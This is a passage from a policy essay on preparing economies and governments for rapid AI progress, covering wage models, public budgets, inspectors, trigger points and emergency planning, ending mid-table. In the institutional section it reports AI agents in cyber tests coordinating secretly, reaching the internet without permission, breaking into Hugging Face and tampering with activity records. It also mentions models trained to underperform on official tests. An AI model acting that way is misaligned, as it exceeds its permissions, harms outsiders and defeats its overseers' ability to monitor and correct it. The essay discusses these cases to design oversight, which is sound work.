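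He replies that the law should first make people pay for the harm their AI does. He would even consider making owners pay when an AI hijacks their equipment, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Since the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, such a cut would return it to where it was two and a half to five years earlier. Industrial chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. Any one body could stop all the chips at once, but it could not exempt particular users. This limits favouritism but still gives the three bodies enormous power.

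### Attack, defence and bad predictions

Many technologies can be used for both attack and defence. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country but could also make it more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, because invaders who are immune to a disease can use it as a weapon. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive.

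These cases show that the label should apply to a particular use rather than to a whole technology. Filters in a school can hardly hurt anyone, but a missile shield's effect depends on how a rival can respond, so its builder should negotiate before building it.

Planners are also bad at prediction. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible. Soviet military censors saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

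Sandberg replies that some effects are easy to foresee. Physicists could tell from the energy in the reactions that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one. Engineers know that quantum computers could break most of today's encryption, and they are already replacing it. Prediction is most reliable when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, and least reliable for general-purpose technologies such as AI. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al 2024) likewise concludes only that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are "sometimes viable".

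When many groups decide independently, a dangerous project is more likely to go ahead by mistake and a good defence is less likely to go unfunded. If ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40%. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of recognising a good defence, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89%. Planners should therefore pool their judgement before allowing risky work, but let many funders back defences separately.

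### How the sorting goes wrong

People tend to prepare for the most vivid technology. Around 2002, nanotechnology was a leading fear, and Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence early partly because it would shorten the dangerous period before defences against tiny self-copying machines were ready. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders how much such judgements follow current public fears. Asking the same five questions about dull technologies, such as air filters, partly corrects for this. Sandberg thinks unglamorous technologies are often a good choice for funders, because neglected work is easier to speed up.

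Plans also go out of date. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that DeepSeek soon reported training a leading model for about $6 million, while other developers were moving spending from training to running their models. A rule based on what a system can do would have stayed useful longer, although capability is harder to measure than cost. If progress were ten times faster than today, a two-year-old plan would be as dated as a twenty-year-old one is now, so plans for the interval need expiry dates and scheduled reviews.

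A table of known technologies leaves out developments nobody has foreseen, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that these may be most of what is coming. Somebody who tried hard in 1925 to predict the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour preparations that improve decisions in general, such as better forecasting and officials who already know how to use AI advice. Planners could also keep part of their budget and staff unassigned, although legislators often cut money that has no stated purpose.

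## Economic preparation

Air filters, vaccine factories and treaty negotiators cost public money, and rich countries raise much of it by taxing pay. If AI replaced many workers, governments would collect less just as more people needed help. The severity of this problem would depend on growth, wages and the *labour share*, the part of all income that goes to workers (about 60% in most rich countries).

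### When wages rise and when they collapse

Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which makes the work that still needs people more valuable. It also pushes wages down by moving workers out of the automated tasks and into the remaining ones, where they compete with one another. Investment pushes wages up because more machines increase demand for the tasks that only people can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) therefore describes the future of wages as a race between automation and investment.

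In one of their examples, workers can lose that race suddenly. The economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and doing more of one task hardly makes up for doing less of another. By their formula, the wage is 2.4 times its starting level when machines can do half of all tasks, and 6.6 times when they can do 80%. It falls to 1.6 times at 90% and returns to its starting level at 91%. By then the remaining tasks can't keep everyone busy, so some people have to do jobs that machines can also do, and nobody earns more than a machine would. As the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 80% to 91%, output grows by half, but labour's share of income falls from 91% to 9%.

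Korinek and Suh also simulated four paths over time:

| Assumption about automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Wages rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
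| Machines soon take over many tasks, but some always need people | Wages collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

If some tasks always need people, the effect on wages depends on how fast machines take over the others. With the figures Korinek and Suh chose, wages eventually grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, by 18% if they take over 9%, and by only 6% if they take over 15%. If they take over more than 18%, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. These numbers aren't forecasts, because they rest on assumptions such as capital that produces half its own value every year.

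Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. If they account for a tenth of production, wages peak after about ten years even on the slowest path, and labor is no longer scarce after 25. Faster technological progress would raise wages, as would reserving some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people. Average wages also hide differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh allowed for different skills, a shrinking group of stars earned more and more while most workers lost out.

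Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a conclusion that sounds happier, which is that total wages stay at or above their level before AI. In his model, AI can do all work, but only by using computing power, which always costs something. A worker ends up earning what it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power while pay levels off, so the labour share falls towards zero. Total wages don't fall below their earlier level because workers could then set up a separate economy without AI and earn as much as before.

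The two models disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing power, and in Korinek and Suh's example wages also end up where they would be with no automation. Today's wages are higher because people already work with a great deal of machinery. Workers who left the AI economy would need machines, land and energy, and would have to outbid it for them. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee then covers only the sum of wages and income from those resources, so someone who owns no land could still be worse off. He expects AI to ease the problem by expanding the supply of energy and usable land.

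His figures also give a rough idea of how long the labour share might take to fall. The world's computers can do about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates for one human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take roughly 10 to 18 years to exceed the combined capacity of four billion workers' brains by enough to lower the labour share to 30%. The labour share would fall sooner if AI could do the work with less computing than a brain uses, as it already can for arithmetic.

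The effect on workers would also depend heavily on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate the cheapest tasks first, and people have time to move to others. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by the need for new methods, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of job almost at once, while people whose work AI can't yet do temporarily earn more. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Korinek lists Anthropic among his affiliations in Chan and colleagues' paper, so neither is fully independent of the industry.

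### The labour figures of 2026

The best-known evidence that AI already affects jobs comes from Stanford's "Canaries" study. In an August update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they aren't claiming that AI has caused a general loss of jobs.

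Even the narrower finding has other possible explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back, which hurt young programmers especially. Sceptics also point out that unemployment among recent graduates has not spiked, but a real effect on exposed jobs could easily leave that figure almost unchanged. Suppose a fifth of young graduates would normally work in such jobs. A 19% fall in employment in those jobs would displace about 4% of all young graduates, and if three-quarters of them found other work, graduate unemployment would rise by about one percentage point.

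The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that pace, half of firms would use it in just under five years. The measure counts a firm where AI drafts a few emails the same as one where AI does most of the work, so it gives little idea of how much labour AI replaces.

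Job figures don't show how close the interval is, because that depends on whether AI can do research, and AI companies employ few researchers. If AI replaced 10,000 of them, that would be about 0.006% of the American workforce, too few to notice in any national statistic. Conversely, AI could take over much routine office work and still be unable to do research. Job figures are useful for deciding when workers need help, but a planner who uses them to predict when the interval will begin will probably prepare too late.

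### A public budget when the labour share halves

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 35% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 21 + 6 = 27, just enough to pay for its services. If AI suddenly halves the labour share to 30 while output stays at 100, wages and capital each bring in 10.5, and revenue falls to 21.

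The gap of 6 closes as the economy grows. Since the government now collects 21% of output, revenue returns to 27 when output reaches 129. If the government also makes up all the take-home pay that workers have lost, output must reach 163. The table shows how long output would take to reach each level and how much the government would have to borrow in the meantime. The borrowing figures are shares of the first year's output and exclude interest.

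| Growth a year | Years short, services only | Borrowing | Years short, services and lost pay | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.5 | 27% | 16.5 | 228% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 8% | 5.1 | 71% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3% | 1.9 | 26% |

A country could cover any of these gaps by borrowing, except probably the one at the top right, which would add more than two years' output to its existing debts.

How quickly the labour share falls matters as much as how quickly the economy grows. If the labour share halved over five years, revenue would cover services throughout at 10% or 30% annual growth. At 3% growth, it would fall short from the first year until the middle of the ninth, though never by more than about 10%. Maintaining total wages takes faster growth than funding services does. Output would have to double while the labour share halved, which over five years takes growth of 15% a year. At 10%, total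 wages would still fall by about a fifth.

The danger is that workers lose their incomes before economic growth arrives. This could easily happen, because software can replace office workers as fast as companies adopt it, while much of the growth can't happen until power stations and factories are built.

The example assumes that public services never cost more than they do today. But public spending would roughly have to keep pace with the economy for nurses and teachers to earn as much as other people. If voters expected it to keep pace, the government would be short by 6% of output every year at any rate of growth. Borrowing can't cover a permanent gap, so the government would need other sources of money.

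### Ways to fill the gap

The costs below apply to the same imaginary economy unless the table gives dollars, and the set-up times are guesses.

| Tool | Cost or yield | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance and automatic benefits | Insurance costs about 0.9% of output a year | 1 to 2 years |
| Taxes on capital | A rate of 24% instead of 15% closes the gap of 6 | Months for existing taxes, years for a new tax on computing power |
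| Public investment fund | Saving 1% of output a year for ten years yields about 0.6% a year | 1 year to create, decades to fill |
| Shares for every citizen | $1 trillion of shares gives each American about $2,900 | 2 to 5 years |
| Windfall commitments | Free to taxpayers, and to companies unless profits become enormous | Months |
| Steering innovation | Some lost output | 5 to 10 years |

*Wage insurance* pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. If people who earned a tenth of all wages each took a 30% pay cut, covering half of their loss would cost 0.9% of output a year. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find a job, so it needs to be paired with benefits that expand automatically when employment falls below an agreed level. An ordinary recession would also trigger this expansion, but people who lose their jobs then need money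 too, and the expansion ends when employment recovers.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats taxes on capital as a second choice while people still consume most of what the economy produces, even though capital is where the income would go. Taxing the ordinary return on investment discourages investment, and in Korinek and Suh's model, investment keeps wages up. A one-off levy on existing wealth would avoid this if investors believed it would not be repeated, but after seeing one levy they would expect another and invest less.

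Some prefer to tax consumption. A permanent 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth, because owners pay the tax when they spend that wealth. A consumption tax takes a larger share of poor people's income, but the government can more than make up for that by paying everyone an equal amount from the proceeds. Governments can also heavily tax *rents*, which are returns above what it takes to get someone to invest, such as the income from bare land, radio frequencies or a unique collection of data. But tax officials can't easily tell whether a huge profit is a rent or the reward for a risky investment that nearly failed.

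A consumption tax raises little revenue if the owners of AI hardly consume. In an industrial explosion, companies might put most of their output into new factories, and AI systems that acted for themselves might never buy anything for people to enjoy. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem at that stage to harvesting a growing forest. Taking too much now reduces later growth, but people never benefit if the government takes nothing. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

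AI companies have also suggested taxes. According to *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has discussed a "token tax" on the use of AI models. OpenAI has suggested that governments may need higher taxes on capital gains and company profits, levies on returns from AI, and incentives for firms to keep and retrain staff. Both companies would pay these taxes and so have an interest in their design. ITIF accepts that governments may need new revenue but opposes any tax on using AI, arguing that it would slow adoption.

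Korinek and Lockwood's analysis partly supports each side. They would apply a token tax to AI used at home for entertainment, through the value-added tax that most countries already have. They would exempt a bakery that uses AI to plan its deliveries, since taxing that use would discourage a cheaper way of getting bread to people. For the same reason, they would mostly postpone taxes on robots and computing hardware until AI systems own a large part of the economy.

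*Public investment funds* avoid this problem because the government owns shares instead of taxing profits. A fund that received 1% of output a year for ten years and earned 5% would hold about 12.6% of a year's output, and its yearly income would cover a tenth of the gap of 6% of output. If AI made its shares ten times as valuable relative to the economy, the income would cover the whole gap. The fund works like insurance, since it pays most when taxes on wages fail. The usual worry is that ministers would use it to reward friendly companies, or would be lenient with AI firms that the state partly owned. A fund that bought a small stake in every large company and gave up its voting rights would remove much of the temptation to reward friends and some of the temptation to be lenient.

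*Giving shares directly to citizens*, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital, would leave politicians with less control than a public fund would. An American whose $2,900 of shares paid a 4% dividend would get about $120 a year, so the scheme would provide a meaningful income only if AI companies became far more valuable. People who needed cash might sell before then, probably to people who were already rich. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would make the shares much like a stake in a public fund. Restrepo suggests a variant in which the public owns computing power, as some countries own their oil, and distributes the returns.

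*Windfall commitments* are promises by AI companies to give away part of any exceptional profit. If a company promised half of its profits above $1 trillion a year and then made $2 trillion, everyone in the world could receive about $60. A company gives up little by making this promise while such profits look unlikely, but if it earned them, it could hide the money in a subsidiary or refuse to pay. The promise would be more reliable if the company wrote it into its legal charter and placed shares in a trust before anyone knew which company would earn the profits.

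*Steering innovation* aims to protect wages before they fall. For example, a government might fund AI that helps nurses diagnose more illnesses and put a small tax on machines that only replace people. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that this helps most where the safety net is weak, because compensating people afterwards works badly there. The benefit grows at first as technology makes labour less valuable. Past a certain point it shrinks, and governments do better to redistribute income and steer technology towards human well-being instead of productivity. Officials may also misjudge which inventions will help workers, and an AI that assists nurses now could replace them in three years. This is a good reason to use broad incentives instead of picking products, but broad incentives could still slow down something useful.

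### Countries with few AI companies, and things that could run short

All these tools work best in a country whose companies earn the profits. A poorer country might get 8% of its income from call centres and office work for foreign clients. If AI halved those earnings, the country would lose 4% of its income and the taxes on it, while the profits went to companies it couldn't tax. Cheap labour, the main advantage of many developing countries, would also be worth less to manufacturers once robots could do factory work.

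Even without a share in the AI industry, such a country can charge value-added tax on AI services that its residents buy from abroad. The United States has threatened tariffs on countries with special taxes on digital services, so a general tax that applies equally to local sellers would be safer. The country can also buy foreign AI shares through a public fund. A very poor country would probably do better to spend the money on a clinic today, but a small holding makes more sense for countries that already invest savings abroad. The poorest countries would depend more on windfall commitments that cover the whole world. Exporters of copper or other scarce minerals might do well if they tax the rents before foreign owners take them.

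Rapid growth could cause shortages even in rich countries. Data centres and robot factories would compete with households for electricity, copper, land and building workers, and could outbid them. A family that spent 8% of its income on energy would spend 16% for the same amount of energy if prices doubled, and more than 20% if its pay also fell by a quarter. Price caps would protect the family but give everyone less reason to save energy. Cash payments would help households without weakening that incentive, and a tax on the windfall gains of mine owners and landowners could fund them. Even with enough money, spare transformers and grid connections take time to supply, so governments should stockpile slow-to-make parts and start on permits before demand jumps.

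### The case for waiting, and what to start anyway

Economists who think early action would be premature have a reasonable case. Employment figures show no general collapse, and Jones and Tonetti's growth model suggests that past patterns of automation would raise growth only slightly over decades. A robot tax passed for an emergency that never came would make a country poorer. Korinek and Lockwood also note that today's tax systems are better prepared than they appear, since many countries already have large consumption taxes and exempt pension savings, so a shift away from taxing work need not be very disruptive. Governments can also act quickly in a crisis. The United States passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief in March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns.

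But that relief depended on existing systems, and many Americans waited weeks for unemployment benefits because state offices could not keep up. It was also meant to last months, whereas a fall in the labour share might be permanent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that policy should be adaptable because Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ so widely. On that view, governments should now build systems that would cost little to maintain if AI stalled, such as a reliable way to pay every household, and write down when larger measures would begin. Chan and colleagues likewise call for emergency plans that cover the labour market. Higher taxes on computing power and a full income for everybody can wait until there is evidence that they are needed.

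If the interval lasts under a year, only systems that already work will help. The labour share is unlikely to halve in that time, because firms adopt technology too slowly, but sudden job losses in a few occupations are possible. The government needs benefits that start automatically at set trigger points, permission to borrow, and up-to-date bank details for its citizens. Commitments to share windfall profits, public shareholdings, and agreements between rival countries also have to be in place before anyone builds superintelligence.

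The danger of a budget gap is greatest if the interval lasts *about five years*, because AI could replace many office workers before industry had grown much. That is long enough to set up wage insurance and pay claims. Parliament can raise consumption taxes and taxes on rents within a year or two, especially if officials have already drafted the laws and tested the collection systems. A public fund created at the start of the interval would still be small at the end, so a fund large enough to matter has to start earlier or receive shares directly from companies.

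Over *twenty years or more*, a fund can grow from ordinary savings, and countries can gradually shift from taxing work to taxing consumption, then to taxing AI-owned capital if AI systems come to own much of the economy. Steering innovation is useful mainly in this case, because it takes years to change what companies invent, and doing so helps only while people using AI still do many jobs better than AI alone.

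## Institutional preparation

Governments could send pandemic relief within weeks in 2020 because they already had the powers and most of the payment systems. They move far more slowly when they have to create the powers first. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. According to the National Law Review, legislators have since postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

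The time treaties take varies more. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989, just over two years after negotiations began in December 1986. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, then more than four years after signature to take effect.

| Process | Rough time | Interval under one year | About five years | Twenty years or more |
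|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing law | Days to weeks | In time | In time | In time |
| Buying and approving a new computer system | 1 to 3 years | Too late | In time for the later years | In time |
| New law, up to enforcement | 2 to 7 years | Too late | Perhaps in time | In time |
| Treaty between major powers | 2 to 15 years | Too late | Only if unusually fast | In time |
| American presidential election | Every 4 years | At most a 25% chance of one | At least one | Five |

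If the period between transformative AI and superintelligence is short, governments will have only the powers, equipment and agreements they start with. Even five years gives them less time than it seems to, because new technologies could arrive early in the period. If a new weapon appeared after two years, a law that was begun at the start and took three years to pass would come a year too late.

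Governments need five things before these technologies arrive: information on how far companies have automated AI research, agreed thresholds for acting, emergency plans that officials have practised, AI advice they can use safely, and limits on how anyone can use the extra power.

### Seeing inside the companies

AI companies use their newest systems internally before selling them, so AI could take over most AI research without outsiders noticing. An unreleased system can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI gave cyber tests to roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately. Chan and colleagues describe how agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According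 to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report AI's share of research contributions, the pace of improvement in algorithms, and how far computing power, data and slow training runs limit progress. Companies would also report how they decide to use a new system more widely, which important research decisions it influences, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also wants the government to get reports on automation, according to *Being Against Handoverism*.

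Reports depend on the company's honesty, so governments could also place inspectors inside the company. American nuclear power stations already have resident inspectors, and bank supervisors offer another model. The inspectors would need records that the AI systems can't alter. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports common transparency rules and public bodies that can test models before deployment. If "deployment" means public release, those tests could come months after the company started using the system for research. Chan and colleagues suggest testing before internal use.

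Placing ten inspectors in each of six companies would cost $24 million a year at $400,000 per inspector, and 50 analysts might cost another $15 million. Governments could limit the burden by covering only companies at the frontier or above some level of research capability. The system would be failing if inspectors first heard about incidents from the press, or if a company released a far better model than they expected from its reports.

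Companies can fairly object that a leak from an inspection would help rivals and foreign spies. To reduce that risk, inspectors could examine technical details only on company premises and send the government only summary figures. An inspector could still remember a new training method and disclose it.

### Agreeing when to act

Visibility is of little use if officials argue for months about what the figures mean. One possible trigger point is when AI does 50% of the labour in machine-learning research. That point is fairly early, since research could go at most twice as fast while people still did the other half at their usual speed.

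It is hard to decide what counts as half. Suppose AI completes 900 tasks that would each take a person an hour, while staff complete 100 tasks that take 20 hours each. AI has done 90% of the tasks but only 31% of the work measured in human hours. Anthropic's own figures are also above half by one measure (over 80% of approved code) and below it by another (26% of research and development work).

The trigger may arrive before governments agree on it. Anthropic's share was 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If it kept rising by five points a month, it would reach 50% in January 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, it would have reached 50% around the start of October 2026. Two figures from one company aren't enough to tell which path is right. If companies reported quarterly and took a month to prepare each report, the latest figures could be four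 months old. On the faster path, the share would rise from 50% to about 94% in that time, so monthly reporting would be much safer.

Using several indicators guards against errors in any one of them. Suppose there are three, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the real event, and their errors are independent:

| Act when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the event |
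|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator passes its limit | 27% | 0.8% |
| Any two pass | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three pass | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Any one indicator could justify a minor response, such as calling ministers together, but a more disruptive response, such as restricting research, should require two. The indicators' errors would overlap, however, because the same companies supply much of the data.

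Companies can also game a trigger. If crossing it brings restrictions, a company can have a person approve work that AI really did, move automated research to a subsidiary, or train a model to do badly on the official test. If crossing it impresses investors, the company can exaggerate how much work AI does. Inspectors could check a random sample of projects and compare the reported share of work done by AI with something harder to disguise, such as how much computing power the company uses to run AI researchers. Protecting whistleblowers would also help. An expert panel could overrule the indicators when companies had clearly manipulated them. A panel with a small staff might cost $5 million a year, and governments would have to protect it from pressure.

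A trigger might also go off during ordinary progress, which is tolerable if the first response causes little disruption and can be reversed. Governments might also wait for a trigger and neglect dangers that build up gradually, which is a reason to keep normal regulation going whether or not a trigger has been reached. The system has already failed if officials keep redefining an indicator just as it approaches its limit.

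### Plans that officials have practised

A trigger should start a plan that names who decides, which law allows them to act, and whom to call. Chan and colleagues want plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. They also want governments to work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular AI research projects, which would be far less disruptive than shutting down a whole building.

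RAND has developed a way to practise such decisions. Players act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They face an AI crisis, discuss options from their staff and recommend what the president should do. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and foreign partners.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI facilities. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also found that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND ran another 26 games, across five scenarios, to find out which capabilities and instructions people would want before AI slipped out of control.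 Games like these are better for finding out which powers and contacts officials lack than for predicting a real crisis, when officials would be tired, frightened and under political pressure.

Employing twenty planners and running regular exercises might cost $10 million a year. The money is wasted if nobody fixes the problems the exercises reveal. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 and found that it was badly prepared, but many of the exercise's recommendations had not been fully carried out when Covid arrived.

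That case also supports the objection that planners prepare for the wrong crisis, since the plan was for influenza and not Covid. But much of a plan is useful in almost any emergency, including the contact lists, legal powers and arrangements for informing the public. Planners could change the scenario each time and put most of their effort into those parts.

*Emergency powers can outlast the emergency.* An expiry date is not enough if the person who holds the powers can renew them. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have kept extending the one declared over Iran in 1979. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless parliament extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60% of members. If technology were moving ten times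 faster, 21 days would bring seven months of progress at today's pace, so a law for the interval might need shorter periods. It should also list which powers the government gets, because a general power to "take necessary measures" has no obvious limit. With shorter periods, parliament could let a useful measure lapse too early.

### AI advice that officials can check

If developments came ten times faster than today, officials would have to absorb a year's worth every five weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing the bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government, and building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before progress speeds up.

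Officials first have to decide which jobs to give AI. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) points out that AI works best when a machine can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Nobody can check advice on a treaty that way, so officials could begin with tasks that are easier to verify, such as finding contradictions in a draft law or tracing each claim in a briefing to its source.

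Governments could also consult models from two different companies. If each model misses a serious flaw 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If they learned from the same material and make the same mistakes, the chance that both miss it stays close to 10%. Using two companies also helps with a conflict of interest, since a government might otherwise ask one company's model how strictly to regulate that company.

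Giving 10,000 officials access to AI at $200 a month each would cost $24 million a year, and secure computers and testing might double that. Testers could hide errors in a few AI-written drafts and count how many of the errors officials catch. If officials miss most of them, or approve nearly everything unchanged, they are no longer really making the decisions.

Critics call plans that let AI systems take charge "handoverism". *Being Against Handoverism* argues that most proposed alternatives are unstable or even worse, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligence. Officials who follow AI advice they can't evaluate would gradually hand over power, even if the law still required a human signature. But if they refuse all AI advice, they will have to deal with companies and foreign governments that use it. A reasonable rule is that the responsible official must be able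 to explain important decisions in their own words and must take longer over irreversible ones. This rule works only while people can still follow the reasons for those decisions.

### Keeping power divided

Chan and colleagues argue that courts, parliaments and rival states can check one another only while none can vastly out-think the others. A group with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Automation also reduces the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. If an illegal order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is a 65% chance that at least one refuses. If one AI system with the same 10% chance of refusing replaces all ten, the chance of a refusal falls to 10%.

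Governments could require the AI systems they use to refuse clearly illegal orders, and publish the instructions those systems follow. They could give legislatures, courts and auditors AI as capable as the executive's, as soon as the executive has it. Citizens' groups would need capable models too, to detect and challenge abuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single government controls them all.

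Buying access and hiring about 100 technical staff for legislatures, courts and auditors might cost $30 million a year. The bigger drawback is delay, which a government in a race with a rival will resent. Secret exceptions to the published instructions would be a clear warning sign, and so would an auditor losing access soon after criticising the executive.

Wider access could give more people dangerous abilities. A court doesn't need a model that will help design a virus, so it can use one with such abilities restricted. Deciding who interprets the law is harder. If the company that builds an AI decides what counts as illegal, the company gains power over the government. It would be safer for the AI to refuse only in clear cases and for courts to settle the rest, but courts would have to decide much faster than they do now.

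### Keeping options open or committing in advance

These five measures leave a country's overall strategy open. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026) argues that the United States could lose options by committing to a strategy too early or too late, and proposes an alternative it calls "Freedom of Action".

Clark describes seven strategies that RAND wants to keep under consideration. Three assume that people and advanced AI can coexist. Under these, America could dominate AI development, develop AI jointly with a group of countries that includes China, or rely on voluntary coordination and strong defences. Another three aim to prevent the danger or survive it, through a verified global halt, force against foreign projects while America stops its own, or protected settlements for survivors. The last is to accelerate AI development and rely on competition to make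 AI safe.

The choice depends on questions nobody can yet answer, such as how close dangerous AI is, whether rivals can agree to hold back, and whether one country could gain a decisive lead. RAND therefore recommends spending on capabilities that would be useful under several possible answers. These include monitoring AI development at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, modernised security agencies, and plans for responding to crises. Clark, who works at Anthropic, thinks this would take a lot of money and that America is putting nearly all its effort into acceleration.

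A government that keeps every option open may never choose one. William MacAskill's proposal for a global convention (dated 26 January 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*) would commit governments to more in advance. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for a month once an expert panel decided that an intelligence explosion was about to begin. During that month, it would host talks on AI, new weapons, space resources, digital minds and protecting democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

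If the signal for starting the talks were agreed in advance, politicians could prepare for them, and by then they would have much better AI advice than they do now. But the best Chinese models may be only about four months behind the best American ones. If the United States paused for a month and China did not, the American lead would shrink by a quarter, and a rival could use that month to try to steal American models. A country that later became overwhelmingly powerful could also ignore any agreement it had signed.

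A month is very little time to draft treaties, so the convention would need nearly complete drafts before it opened. Delegates took two months to finish the United Nations Charter in 1945, starting from a draft that the great powers had prepared. MacAskill expects the convention to help mainly if the fast period lasts from several months to a few years. Delegates might arrive too late if the period is shorter, and ordinary diplomacy might be enough if it is much longer.

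The two plans fit together fairly well. RAND's monitoring and verification would make a joint pause more credible, and the convention would provide the agreed moment for action that "Freedom of Action" lacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, instead proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry resilient, without disrupting its progress. *AI 2040* would slow progress the most, delaying superintelligence until 2040.

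### Early rules for space and digital minds

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't make clear who owns material mined there. American law has let companies own such material since 2015. A company could therefore occupy the best site on the Moon without formally claiming it. An early agreement could make rights to a site expire unless the holder uses it, limit how much any one country can occupy, and reserve some sites for latecomers. Countries have little to lose from such limits now, because none can exploit space on a large scale. Limits based on poor guesses could discourage useful projects, so the agreement should include a date for revising them.

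*Digital minds* are AI systems or emulated brains that might have experiences. If they can suffer and the law treats them as property, their owners could harm enormous numbers of them. But if the law gives each of them a vote, anyone who can make enough copies can win an election. Early rules could give basic protection against cruelty to systems that show credible signs of experience, but withhold votes from copies until people have found a fair way to count them.

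Idaho and Utah have already barred AI from becoming a legal person. This prevents companies from using AI systems to avoid responsibility, but it could be hard to reverse if evidence emerged that AI systems have experiences. A provisional rule with a compulsory review after five years would keep the question open. If AI is advancing quickly, the review should come much sooner.

### What laws and agreements cover in late 2026

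California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but they don't have to report how much of their research is done by AI. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the AI Act. Chan and colleagues judge that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

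On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

Axios reported in September that the United States and China have also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue their dialogue, with another exchange due by November. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) points to an earlier success, the November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

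| Law or agreement | Visibility | Trigger points | Emergency plans | AI advice | Checks on power |
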